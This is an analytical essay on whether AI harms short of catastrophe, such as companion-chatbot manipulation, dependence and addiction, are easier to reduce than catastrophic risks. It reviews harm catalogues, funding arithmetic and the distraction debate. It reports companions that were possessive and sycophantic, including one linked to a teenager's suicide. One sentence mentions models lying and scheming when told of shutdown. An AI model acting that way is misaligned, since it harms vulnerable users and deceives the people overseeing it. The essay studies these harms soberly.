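# AI harms short of catastrophe, and whether they are easier to reduce than catastrophic risks

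## What these harms are and how they are catalogued

AI harms short of catastrophe are the injuries that artificial intelligence does to people without killing millions or changing the course of civilisation. A chatbot can mislead its users, keep them talking for hours longer than they intended, or crowd out their friends. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how much effort should go into reducing these harms compared with the risk that AI will one day cause a disaster. They disagree partly about whether the smaller harms are easier to reduce, which is less certain than it sounds.

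A teenage boy in Florida formed an attachment to a character on Character.AI, a service on which users talk with invented personalities. According to *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025), the character was repeatedly possessive, and the boy withdrew from the people around him as the relationship intensified. He killed himself shortly after the chatbot asked him to "come home". Knox and colleagues write only that isolation and dependency appear to have contributed to his death. The isolation came first, and isolation of that kind can happen in many homes without leading to a death or news coverage.

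### Terms and their disputed edges

Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The term is defined by its effect rather than by a particular technology, so people can disagree about whether a given system is transformative until the change is visible. Harms that come before that point, or that do not depend on reaching it, are pre-transformative. The Florida case is an example. A pandemic that a terrorist started with help from a chatbot no better than today's would be another, so pre-transformative harms can be of any size.

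Very large harms are usually called catastrophic. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, sets the threshold at more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion US dollars in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things such as democratic norms. "Everyday harms" is a convenient but loose name for everything below that threshold, since the next level down on the same scale includes harms that cause up to a million deaths.

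The thresholds may not be equivalent either. Saeri and colleagues concede that a lasting authoritarian takeover might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. A purely financial loss, by contrast, counts as "catastrophic" at a much lower level of harm than a deadly one does. Equating $100 billion with a million deaths values each life at $100,000, whereas US agencies that weigh the cost of safety rules value a life in the millions of dollars.

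Grey and Segerie (2025) draw the line elsewhere. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, they call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10 per cent of the world's population, across many countries, but humanity can still recover. They place individual and local risks below this level and existential risks, from which humanity never regains its full potential, above it. Ten per cent is roughly 800 million people, so an attack that killed two million people in one region could fall below the threshold, while a mild bad habit among a billion chatbot users might meet it if one takes "affects" literally. Their historical examples, the Black Death and the 1918 influenza, suggest that they mean more serious harm than that.

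Manipulation is harder to define. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. It contrasts this with rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments so that the person authentically endorses the new belief. Many ethicists think manipulation is wrong regardless of its consequences, because manipulated people are not in control of their own behaviour. Researchers disagree about where legitimate influence stops. AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, are a hard case. Suppose a company trains one to keep conversations going, and it learns to make users feel guilty about leaving, though nobody at the company intended that. Whether this counts as manipulation depends on whether a sales target or a training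 objective can count as a manipulator's goal.

Dependence means relying on a system so much that its absence causes distress, or that one's own abilities or relationships suffer. Heavy use alone is not dependence, because an accountant who works in spreadsheets all day may sensibly rely on them. Bengio and colleagues also use a narrower term, emotional dependence, which involves intense need and craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, and habits of mind such as self-deception. The choice of definition affects estimates of how common dependence is, because far more people would be upset to lose a chatbot than crave it.

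In 1990 the psychiatrist Aviel Goodman proposed two criteria for addiction, both of which must hold. The person repeatedly fails to control a behaviour and continues it despite significant harm. A student who can no longer write an essay without a chatbot, and is content with that, is dependent on it but not addicted. One who resolves every night to log off at eleven, is still typing at three and is failing at school meets both criteria. *Considering the Definition of Addiction*, a review of the concept, covers loss of control and negative consequences as well as feeling different, preoccupation with the behaviour and temporary satiation. No diagnostic manual lists an AI addiction, and some researchers doubt that the term should be applied to AI use.

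### Five catalogues

The first catalogue to shape the field predates ChatGPT. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, most of them at the AI laboratory DeepMind, worked on it from autumn 2020 to summer 2021. They gathered risks from research in AI ethics, AI safety, linguistics and the social sciences, from civil society organisations and from news reports, and added some from their own experience. They sorted the resulting 21 risks into six areas:

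- discrimination, exclusion and toxicity
- information hazards, such as leaks of private data
- misinformation
- malicious uses
- harms from human-computer interaction
- automation, access and environmental harms

Overreliance and manipulation both fall in the fifth area, and both begin with users' trust in a chatbot. Because it writes like a person, users credit it with a person's empathy and judgement and act on its advice without checking it. They also confide things they would keep from other people, and a chatbot can steer the conversation towards more of these disclosures. Targeted manipulation by criminals falls under malicious uses instead. In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues labelled each risk either "observed" or "anticipated", and they labelled overreliance and manipulation "anticipated". They mention addiction only in passing, noting that somebody might use what people confide to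 build addictive applications and citing research on video recommenders that encouraged excessive use.

Weidinger and colleagues wanted their catalogue to cover risks that developers could act on, so they excluded anything that depended on capabilities several years away, including superintelligence. They also left out the benefits of language models, the working conditions of the people who label training data, and risks specific to a single application, such as a companion app.

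More lists followed, and Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) set out to merge them in *The AI Risk Repository*, which they have kept expanding. Their systematic search found 17,288 records. They screened 7,945 of these using a machine-learning tool, read 91 in full and kept 43. Experts' suggestions brought the total to 74 frameworks in the March 2026 version, from which the team extracted 1,725 risks. They tried to sort these risks into an existing classification and changed it until all the relevant ones fit. The resulting classification has seven domains and 24 types. The first six domains correspond, in the same order, to Weidinger and colleagues' six areas. The seventh covers failures of AI systems themselves, including topics that Weidinger and colleagues had deliberately left out, such as AI that pursues its own goals.

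Type 5.1, "Overreliance and unsafe use", covers both emotional and material dependence, and type 5.2 covers loss of agency, including people who let AI make so many decisions that their own thinking weakens. Manipulation is harder to look up because it appears in the descriptions of five types across three domains: influence campaigns, fraud, overreliance, AI that pursues its own goals, and AI with dangerous capabilities. None of the 24 types is named for addiction.

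Slattery and colleagues also sorted the risks by whether a human or an AI system causes them, whether anyone intends them, and whether they arise before or after release. About a fifth of the risks they coded fitted neither "human" nor "AI", because the source was vague or the trouble came from the two interacting. Dependence on AI may belong in this group, and the team admits that dividing risks between people and machines simplifies what happens. Their search excluded non-English work and frameworks about a single category of risk. The second exclusion would rule out most specialist studies of AI companions. The team has also not yet tested whether outsiders would sort new risks the same way.

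The *International AI Safety Report*, by contrast, is a synthesis of research for policymakers. Over 100 experts contributed to it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It groups risks under malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Manipulation is under malicious use, alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. Emotional dependence is under systemic risks, in a chapter on human autonomy that follows one on jobs. The report therefore separates two harms that Weidinger and colleagues had traced to the same misplaced trust. Bengio and colleagues recognise that the categories overlap, since their chapter on manipulation includes products that manipulate users without anyone intending it. Addiction appears only as a behaviour that AI companions might encourage.

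The 2026 edition of this catalogue deliberately covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do, so it can exclude a well-documented harm just because the harm is old. It drops the bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harms that the 2025 edition addressed.

Knox and colleagues started from the product, listing 18 traits of AI companions that could do harm. They drew these from real incidents, expert discussion and science fiction, which they argue is useful because novelists and film-makers can notice a risk long before academics discuss it. The team, which included people from computer science, psychology, law and English, included traits it found plausibly harmful. It then linked them to eight possible causes and eleven kinds of harm. For example, engagement optimisation, which means designing or training a product to increase how often and how long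 people use it, may produce a companion with "high attachment anxiety". Such a companion sends needy messages and objects when the user mentions other people. The user may then see less of those people to avoid conflict. Knox and colleagues present all of these links as hypotheses.

The 18 traits describe the AI, so they don't include dependence or addiction, which happen to the user. Manipulation appears mainly as a behavior of an anxiously attached companion, although persuasiveness has its own entry. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests, also has its own entry.

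The same work contains the most careful definition of harm in any of these catalogues. A companion harms someone if it leaves that person worse off overall than they would have been without it, or worse off than they would have been with a more responsibly designed one. Under the second comparison, a possessive chatbot can harm a very lonely man even if he is better off with it than with no company at all, provided its makers could have built one that encouraged him to call his sister. Critics could object that this standard is too strict, since almost any product could be better. The catalogue treats bias, privacy and disinformation only where they touch on companionship, and most of its causal claims have yet to be tested experimentally.

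*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, October 2026) presents a catalogue of AI harms drawn from public posts rather than drawn up by a committee of experts. The team, nearly all of them at Google, collected 5.7 million posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in 1,000 forums on the discussion site Reddit. A language model picked out 575,000 posts about harm from AI, extracted short descriptions of each complaint (such as "sycophancy and excessive agreement"), merged the duplicates and arranged the most frequent into 12 categories with 47 subtypes. The team did not show the model any existing catalogue, so that the headings would come from the posts.

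Addiction finally appears by name here, in the subtype "AI Addiction, Dependency, and Over-reliance", which belongs to the category of psychological distress. Its description mentions withdrawal symptoms, social isolation and a weakened ability to solve problems alone. The subtype combines three things that the definitions above separate, so a post about forgetting how to code and a post about sleepless nights with an AI companion can be classified the same way. There are subtypes for recommender systems, scams, deepfakes and political propaganda, but none for a chatbot that manipulates the person using it. One explanation is that people cannot complain about an influence they do not notice, and going unnoticed is part of what makes an influence manipulative.

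Rowe and colleagues compared their headings with the 24 types in *The AI Risk Repository*. Their headings covered 13 fully, 8 in part and 3 not at all: concentration of power, environmental harm and the welfare of AI systems. These gaps are unsurprising, since people were writing about their own daily lives. The team also found posts about grief over companions that a company had altered or shut down. It found no direct equivalent in the expert catalogues it reviewed, although Knox and colleagues had described the same thing in 2025 as "vulnerability to product sunsetting". The method has clear weaknesses. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and the team did not include comments. When two researchers checked a sample, they found that about three in ten of the posts the model had flagged were not about harm from AI.

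### One event under two headings

When the Florida boy had stopped seeing his friends but nothing worse had happened, his case would have fit Slattery and colleagues' category of overreliance and unsafe use. In describing that category, they note that relying on AI can weaken social ties. Knox and colleagues discuss him under high attachment anxiety, and again under sycophancy because a delusion that the chatbot encouraged appears to have played a part in his death.

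Both headings fit. "Overreliance" describes what the user does, so it suggests remedies aimed at users, such as warnings, school lessons or time limits. "Attachment anxiety" describes how the product behaves, so it suggests changing the product, for instance so that a companion replies warmly when the boy mentions plans for Saturday. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) sorted by neither in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*. They surveyed 960 people in the United States about twelve "failure modes", recurring patterns of breakdown such as hallucination or malicious use, reasoning that these carry over to new uses of AI better than a list of specific risks does. Because catalogues sort harms differently, adding up cases across several of them risks counting the boy twice or missing him.

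A larger gap is that catalogue entries give neither the probability of an event nor the size of its consequences, which Li and colleagues combine in their definition of risk. Slattery and colleagues say they could not capture likelihood or severity. Multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with each other, appear in 7 per cent of their frameworks, but this measures how many authors had thought of the subject. Post counts can mislead in the same way, because a post about a formatting problem counts the same as one about a suicide attempt. Rowe and colleagues' data contain 99,458 posts about minor annoyances and 5,393 about severe mental health crises, a ratio of 18 to one.

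### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Choosing between problems takes numbers that catalogues do not hold. The effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, has a standard way of arranging those numbers. It breaks the value of extra effort into three factors:

**good done per extra unit of resources = scale × tractability × neglectedness**

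The table shows the unit for each factor, with figures for an imaginary problem on which the world already spends 20 million dollars a year.

| Factor | What it measures | Unit | Invented figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | How much good it does to solve part of the problem | Good done per percentage point solved | 1,000 years of distress avoided |
| Tractability | How far the problem yields to a proportional increase in effort | Percentage points solved per 1% more resources | 0.1 |
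| Neglectedness | How much one more unit adds to what the problem already receives | % more resources per extra million dollars | 5 |

The product is 1,000 × 0.1 × 5, or 500 years of distress avoided for an extra million dollars. Points solved cancel between scale and tractability, and percentage increases cancel between tractability and neglectedness. If the world already spent 200 million dollars on the problem, an extra million would increase spending by only 0.5 per cent and avoid 50 years of distress. If any factor is zero, the product is zero, so an extra dollar achieves nothing on an enormous problem that nobody knows how to reduce.

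The same arithmetic works for a catastrophe that may never happen. Scale is then the expected harm, which is the size of the disaster multiplied by its probability, so a 1 per cent chance of a million deaths counts as 10,000 deaths. "Solving" a tenth of the problem means cutting that probability by a tenth, to 0.9 per cent, which would save 1,000 lives in expectation.

People who call a harm "easy to reduce" may be referring to either of two of these factors. They may mean that it is tractable, so each proportional increase in effort reduces it substantially, or that it is neglected, so the first few million dollars would achieve a lot because hardly anyone has tried. A harm that looks easy because it is neglected can stop looking easy once funders arrive. Tractability also changes as spending grows, since people tend to use up the cheap remedies first, so an estimate of it holds only near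 the current level of effort.

The definitions and catalogues raise two further difficulties. Comparing scale requires a common unit, and there is no agreed way to weigh a death against a year of loneliness or a weakened parliament, as the inconsistent measures of catastrophic harm already show. Applying the formula also requires deciding where one problem stops and the next begins. If the problem is "emotional dependence on companions", its scale is modest and few people work on it. If it is widened to "harm from chatbots", the scale grows, but the problem looks far less neglected because money already goes to chatbot safety of every kind. Either boundary works as long as all three factors use the same one. An advocate who takes the scale from the wide problem and the budget from the narrow one can make almost any cause look cost-effective.

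## The case for putting everyday harms first

People who would put everyday harms first usually make four simple claims rather than argue from the formula for scale, tractability and neglectedness. They say that the harms are already happening, that they fall on identifiable people, that known remedies exist, and that the companies causing the harms gain when everyone else neglects them. Anyone who accepts all four claims will find it hard to justify waiting to address these harms, because they continue in the meantime and the catastrophe may never come.

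The Center for Humane Technology, an American campaign group, spent years warning that social media companies profit from capturing people's attention. It now thinks AI companies profit from people's capacity to form bonds, and in *Welcome to the Attachment Economy* (2026) it blames chatbots for lost jobs, broken marriages, psychiatric hospitalisations and suicides. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2024), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender point instead to wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through management software.

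*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) adds deskilling, the gradual loss of abilities that people hand over to a machine. It cites an observational study in which doctors became worse at colonoscopies after continuous exposure to an AI assistant. In a trial with almost 1,000 consultants, those with a chatbot did better at data-science tasks but were less able to answer technical questions about the skills involved. The evidence on addiction is thinner. Most of the studies use self-reports from a single point in time, so researchers can't tell from them whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people turn to chatbots. Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that nobody yet has good data on how widespread AI addiction is.

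Lawsuits have identified some of the victims. The Florida boy whose companion asked him to come home was Sewell Setzer III, aged 14. Adam Raine was 16 when he killed himself in April 2025, and his parents have sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. *The Twisted Consequences of Chatbots* (First Things) reports that seven lawsuits were filed against OpenAI on one day in November 2025. Four blamed ChatGPT for suicides, and three came from people who said it had provoked a mental health crisis. These are allegations, and Cambridge's Bennett School (2025) cautions that the psychological mechanisms behind such deaths remain unclear. Named victims are also poor evidence of how often a harm happens, and the formula counts a death that nobody can trace to a chatbot as much as one that reaches a court.

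People who hold this view describe the remedies as simple. Tech Policy Press' *AI Chatbots Are Not Therapists* recommends time limits, erasing past chats to prevent emotional continuity, regular reminders that the chatbot is not a person, and blocks on risky topics. Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, wants limits on manipulative companions for children and stronger product liability, and calls such steps "simple, uncontroversial" in *The Narrow Path* (2025). In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Taking on the AI Con*, Bender described workers' right to organise as an important kind of AI regulation, and Hanna gave the example of the Hollywood writers who struck for 148 days in 2023.

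A well-known remedy may still be unproven. Chalkidis and Søgaard propose that chatbots ask users questions that make them think, suggest breaks, and shut down after a set time. They write that these measures still need to be tested, and they expect addicted users to ignore a mere suggestion.

The claim about profit has better support. The Star's *AI chatbots want you hooked* (2025), an opinion column, quotes the founder of the AI companion company Ex-Human, who thinks conversational AI should "prioritise emotional engagement". He boasted that users spent longer with his chatbots than on Instagram, YouTube or TikTok. Bernstein's *From bans to recalls* (2026) argues that no companion company can make its product safe alone, because it would lose users to its rivals. That is a reason for a rule that binds them all. She thinks the bans some legislators have proposed would work, since they would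 act like product recalls and apply only to children's use of bots that simulate companionship.

More use does not always mean more profit. Chalkidis and Søgaard point out that many chatbots already cut off free users after a certain amount of text, for financial reasons. A company that charges a flat monthly fee might prefer customers who keep paying but chat less.

These writers don't all mean the same thing by "first". Hanna and Bender regard extinction as an imaginary scenario, so they treat the scale of that problem as close to zero and rank everyday harms above it. Harris does fear losing control of AI. He was sceptical until tests showed models lying and scheming after being told that they would be shut down. He uses social media as a warning about what happens when a society ignores incentives, and he wants society to act on both kinds of risk. Chalkidis and Søgaard don't estimate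 catastrophic risk. They complain that addiction and deskilling get far less attention than other AI harms.

### Counting the neglect

Chalkidis and Søgaard tried to measure that gap. They ran keyword searches on technical reports and safety documents for about 30 model versions from seven developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, published between 2022 and 2025, and read the passages they found. They counted a topic if the developer discussed it, tested for it or intended to reduce it. Developers covered discrimination and hate speech from the beginning, and paid more attention to cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons over the last two years of the period. Chalkidis and Søgaard found deskilling and addiction "distinctly underplayed".

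They ran a similar search on the papers at leading AI conferences. These conferences published about 18,000 papers in 2025, of which more than 2,000 concerned AI safety. Only 10 of the safety papers dealt with threats to users' thinking or mental health. They found no papers on deskilling from 2022 to 2025, and only two on addiction. One, from 2025, calls for regulation to prevent a "digital heroin". The other, from 2023, is about how to suggest breaks so as to sustain users' long-term engagement, according to its title.

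Modest errors would not close so wide a gap, but the figure of 10 is less reliable than it looks. For the conferences, Chalkidis and Søgaard searched only titles and abstracts, and they had too many papers to check the hits by hand. Their published keywords for addiction are "addiction", "over-reliance", "addictive", "dopamine" and "dependence". The list doesn't include "sycophancy" or "manipulation", so the search could easily have missed a paper on why models flatter their users, even though Chalkidis and Søgaard associate flattery with addiction.

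Chalkidis and Søgaard's choice of conferences matters too. They cite a survey of critical thinking among office workers as evidence of deskilling, but it appeared at a human-computer interaction conference that they did not search. They did check one conference on fairness and accountability and found a similar pattern there. They also admit that developers' documents are an incomplete record of what developers do. OpenAI, for instance, collaborated on a four-week trial of emotional dependence with nearly 1,000 people. Chalkidis and Søgaard ask readers to treat their results as a baseline.

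They also argue that the most common uses of AI should get the most attention, and cite a 2025 ranking in which therapy and companionship were the most common uses of generative AI. That ranking drew mainly on Reddit posts, and people may be more likely to post about a chatbot that comforted them than about one that edited their writing. They also cite a report, written partly by OpenAI, in which practical guidance, writing and looking for information made up nearly 78 per cent of ChatGPT use.

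### Why so few people work on addiction

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons for the neglect, and say that the list rests heavily on their own perception:

- Companies work first on what the law covers, such as discrimination and illegal content.
- They also work on what makes a product sell. Users want accurate answers and no abuse, whereas a chatbot that sends them away loses traffic.
- Some harms are more tangible than others. A slur is visible in the text, but a growing dependence is hard to spot early.
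- Researchers prefer problems on which they can expect quick progress, partly because their careers depend on publishing.
- Academics tend to follow the AI industry, which has the money, the computers and much of the talent.

If addiction is neglected because of regulation, profit or industry influence, those causes don't make it harder to reduce, and a new law or independent funding could change each of them. Low tangibility and researchers' preference for easy problems would weaken the case. If researchers avoid addiction because it is difficult to detect and measure, it is less tractable than hate speech or violent content, and the first million dollars spent on it will achieve less than its neglect alone would suggest.

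An annotator can read one of a model's replies and mark it as toxic or not, but no single reply shows that a user is addicted. To detect addiction, somebody would have to follow whole conversations, probably over weeks, and know something about the user's sleep, work and friends. Chalkidis and Søgaard likewise write that assessing these harms may require moderation within and across dialogues.

Some of this difficulty may result from neglect. Toxic text became easier to detect after researchers spent years building datasets and tests for it, and nobody has yet made a comparable effort on addiction. Chalkidis and Søgaard show that addiction is probably harder to work on than other everyday harms, but not that it is harder than preventing a catastrophe.

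### The distraction argument

Many critics add that talk of human extinction draws effort away from present harms. Hanna and Bender accuse corporate laboratories of publishing reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They continued this criticism in a May 2026 podcast episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, about Senator Bernie Sanders, who had hosted a panel on AI as an existential threat. Some critics also suspect AI companies' motives, according to a BBC article excerpted in Information for Practice's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*. They think fear of an apocalypse suits the companies because it hides the damage the companies are already doing. Technology leaders reply that their warnings are honest and that safety is a priority now as well as later.

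Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument from articles and interviews:

1. Talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems.
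2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but Swoboda and colleagues doubt both premises. They agree that investment soared, with funding for generative AI rising nearly eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. They also agree that executives are prominent, but note that tobacco and energy executives became prominent by playing risks down. This last point is persuasive, because a company that wanted to avoid regulation would be taking a strange risk by telling legislators that its product might kill everyone.

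Swoboda and colleagues' evidence on companies and politicians is weaker because it consists of a few examples. Google's chief executive called biased and inaccurate pictures from the company's image generator "unacceptable" in 2024 and took the feature offline. This shows that a scandal can get a company's attention, but it doesn't show what the company's lobbyists discuss with legislators. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. The researchers take this as a sign that politicians still attend to the present. A critic could answer that legislators spent time on the vetoed bill that they might have given to something else.

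They dispute the second premise, arguing that attention is not always zero-sum because rules aimed at today's systems may also lower the risk from later ones. They concede some trade-offs. Cleaning bias and abuse out of training data may help with present harms but do nothing to prevent extinction. They also make the critics' argument harder to prove than it needs to be, by requiring all four effects to be real when any one of them might cause some distraction. Risto Uuk, one of the seven authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023.

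The word "distraction" also assumes that extinction risk doesn't deserve the attention it gets, which is what the argument is supposed to prove. If the chance of extinction is negligible, attention to it is wasted even when it takes nothing away from present harms, but if the chance is substantial, some loss of attention to those harms may be worth accepting. Showing that concern about extinction draws attention away from present harms therefore would not settle which risk should come first.

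### Tests on the public

The best direct test is by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in Britain, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants read five news headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. In Study 1, people rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Study 2 introduced ratings of how likely these outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be, and Study 3 used all three measures.

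As expected, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The figures that matter for the distraction argument are the same headlines' effects on ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group. A dash means that Hoes and Gilardi report no result.

| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
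|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If reading about extinction distracted people from immediate harms, the numbers in the table should be negative, but only one is. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points. Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, some of which would seem to succeed by luck, so they applied a stricter standard, which this result narrowly missed. Study 3, which was larger, did not repeat the result. The only figure in the table that clearly passes the stricter standard is a rise of 0.18 in Study 1, in the opposite direction. Participants in every group of Study 3 also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate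 harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage, since participants saw five headlines once. They could also rate both kinds of risk highly without any trade-off, while a legislator who spends an afternoon on one cannot spend it on the other. Hoes's statement to the University of Zurich was more careful than the paper's title. She said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

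Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked which messages would move people to act, for instance by signing a petition. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages on six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk ranked last. Messages about mental health also did poorly, largely because of one about an AI therapist that made a user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme was about average.

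Forced choices of this kind show which message is stronger, but not whether hearing one makes people care less about another. They do suggest that talk of extinction has limited power to engage the public, and that a campaign on everyday harms would do better to talk about children than about mental health in general. Trippenbach and colleagues want to use everyday concerns to build public demand for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk, so they treat the two causes as complementary. They also note that people judge how common an event is by how easily they can recall an example. A campaign built on a few terrible deaths can therefore succeed without anyone knowing how many people are affected.

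### Money, experts and laws

Critics such as Hanna and Bender worry mainly about regulators and institutions, whose priorities can shift even if public opinion does not. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) accept that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against distraction in individuals, but regard the effects on political agendas, funding, expertise and regulation as an open question.

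Swoboda and colleagues rely on an analysis of attention data from 2023, when public warnings of extinction multiplied. Google searches for critics of present harms and for their organisations mostly held steady or rose. After accounting for general interest in AI, the analysis found that a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero, and a model this simple cannot rule out other causes.

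Funding also continued. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years. That November, ten American philanthropies announced plans to spend more than $200 million on present harms. But foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, and nobody knows what these groups would have received without the warnings. A proper test would compare their funding with that of similar causes outside AI over several years.

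The record on government is mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. At the British government's AI summit a few days later, three of the four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, though an international meeting may be a better place to discuss global risks. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords has warned, as the critics do, that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. Sanders's panel is the sort of event the critics fear, but calling it a distraction would require evidence that he did less for workers as a result.

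Chalkidis and Søgaard's own figures are the most useful evidence on expertise. The largest groups of safety papers at the conferences they searched were about false information and about discrimination and hate speech, which are mostly everyday harms. Substantially fewer papers covered malicious uses, including weapons and cyberattacks. Research on AI escaping human control was not one of their categories, so the counts do not measure how many researchers it has attracted. They do show that addiction has been losing researchers' attention to other present-day harms, and it probably would have done so even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

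## The case for putting catastrophic risks first

Someone can accept most of the case for working on everyday harms and still think that the next million dollars should go to preventing catastrophe. There are four arguments for this view, and each can fail while the others hold. A catastrophe could kill billions, survivors might never recover, and few people work on preventing one. Everyday harms are also visible, so courts, customers and voters may deal with them without any special effort.

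### The stakes

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) makes the broadest version of the argument from scale. The existential risks he writes about include extinction, a permanent collapse of civilization, and a dystopia with no way out. The Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, long enough for millions of future generations. Extinction would kill everyone alive and also prevent those generations from existing.

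The philosopher William MacAskill argues along similar lines, and Shulman and Thornley summarise the reasoning in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* The expected number of future people is enormous, their lives will be good in expectation, and a future with more good lives is better, other things being equal. Many people reject the last claim. They think that a couple who decides against a third child deprives nobody of anything, and that the end of humanity would be terrible mainly for those who die in it.

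Shulman and Thornley add that if extinction is that bad, governments should demand extreme sacrifices from living people to reduce the risk by even a minuscule amount. Voters would not tolerate this, so they leave future generations out of their calculation and use the cost-benefit test that US agencies apply to road safety. Their example is a ten-year American programme against engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people.

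1. The programme costs less than $400 billion and lowers the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
2. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so for 330 million Americans the programme saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
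4. Discounting by 7 per cent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

If the programme lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, its benefits exceed its costs by about 60 per cent, even though Shulman and Thornley count only American lives and choose cautious figures for the value of a life and the discount rate. Their best guess is that the programme would lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points. But nobody has measured even the smaller reduction. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds like this one, and judge that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. If the true figure is a tenth of that, the benefits fall to about $65 billion, which is less than the programme costs.

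AI safety and governance also account for little of the money, at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley itemise. Most of the rest goes on pandemics. By the same arithmetic, the AI work would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by 0.0015 percentage points, or about one chance in 65,000. Meeting that modest requirement would show that the work is worth its cost, but a programme against everyday harms might pass the same test by a wider margin.

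### A worked comparison

Ranking the two kinds of work requires figures for both, and those below are invented. Suppose a funder has an extra $100 million, and there is a 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe that would kill a billion people who would each have lived another 40 years. If it happened, 40 billion years of life would be lost, so the expected loss is 400 million years. If the money removes a thousandth of that risk, it saves 400,000 years in expectation.

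The funder could instead spend the money on reducing dependence on chatbots. Twenty million people are dependent enough to lose the equivalent of a tenth of a year of healthy life each, or 2 million years in total. The money would prevent a twentieth of this loss, or 100,000 years.

| Assumptions about the catastrophe | Years saved by catastrophe work | Years saved by dependence work | Better use of the money |
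|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 400,000 | 100,000 | Catastrophe, 4 to 1 |
| Probability ten times higher | 4,000,000 | 100,000 | Catastrophe, 40 to 1 |
| Probability ten times lower | 40,000 | 100,000 | Dependence, 2.5 to 1 |
| Share removed ten times higher | 4,000,000 | 100,000 | Catastrophe, 40 to 1 |
| Share removed ten times lower | 40,000 | 100,000 | Dependence, 2.5 to 1 |
| Both ten times lower | 4,000 | 100,000 | Dependence, 25 to 1 |

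With the starting figures, catastrophe work wins because of its scale, even though the same money solves fifty times as large a share of the dependence problem. But a tenfold fall in either the probability of catastrophe or the share of that risk the money removes reverses the ranking. The ranking depends on the product of the two, which is the amount by which the money lowers the chance of catastrophe. That amount starts at one in 100,000, and the two options tie at one in 400,000, a difference no existing method could detect.

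The estimate for dependence could be just as wrong. If the money prevents 1/200 of the loss instead of 1/20, it saves 10,000 years. Catastrophe work then still saves more years, even if its probability is ten times lower.

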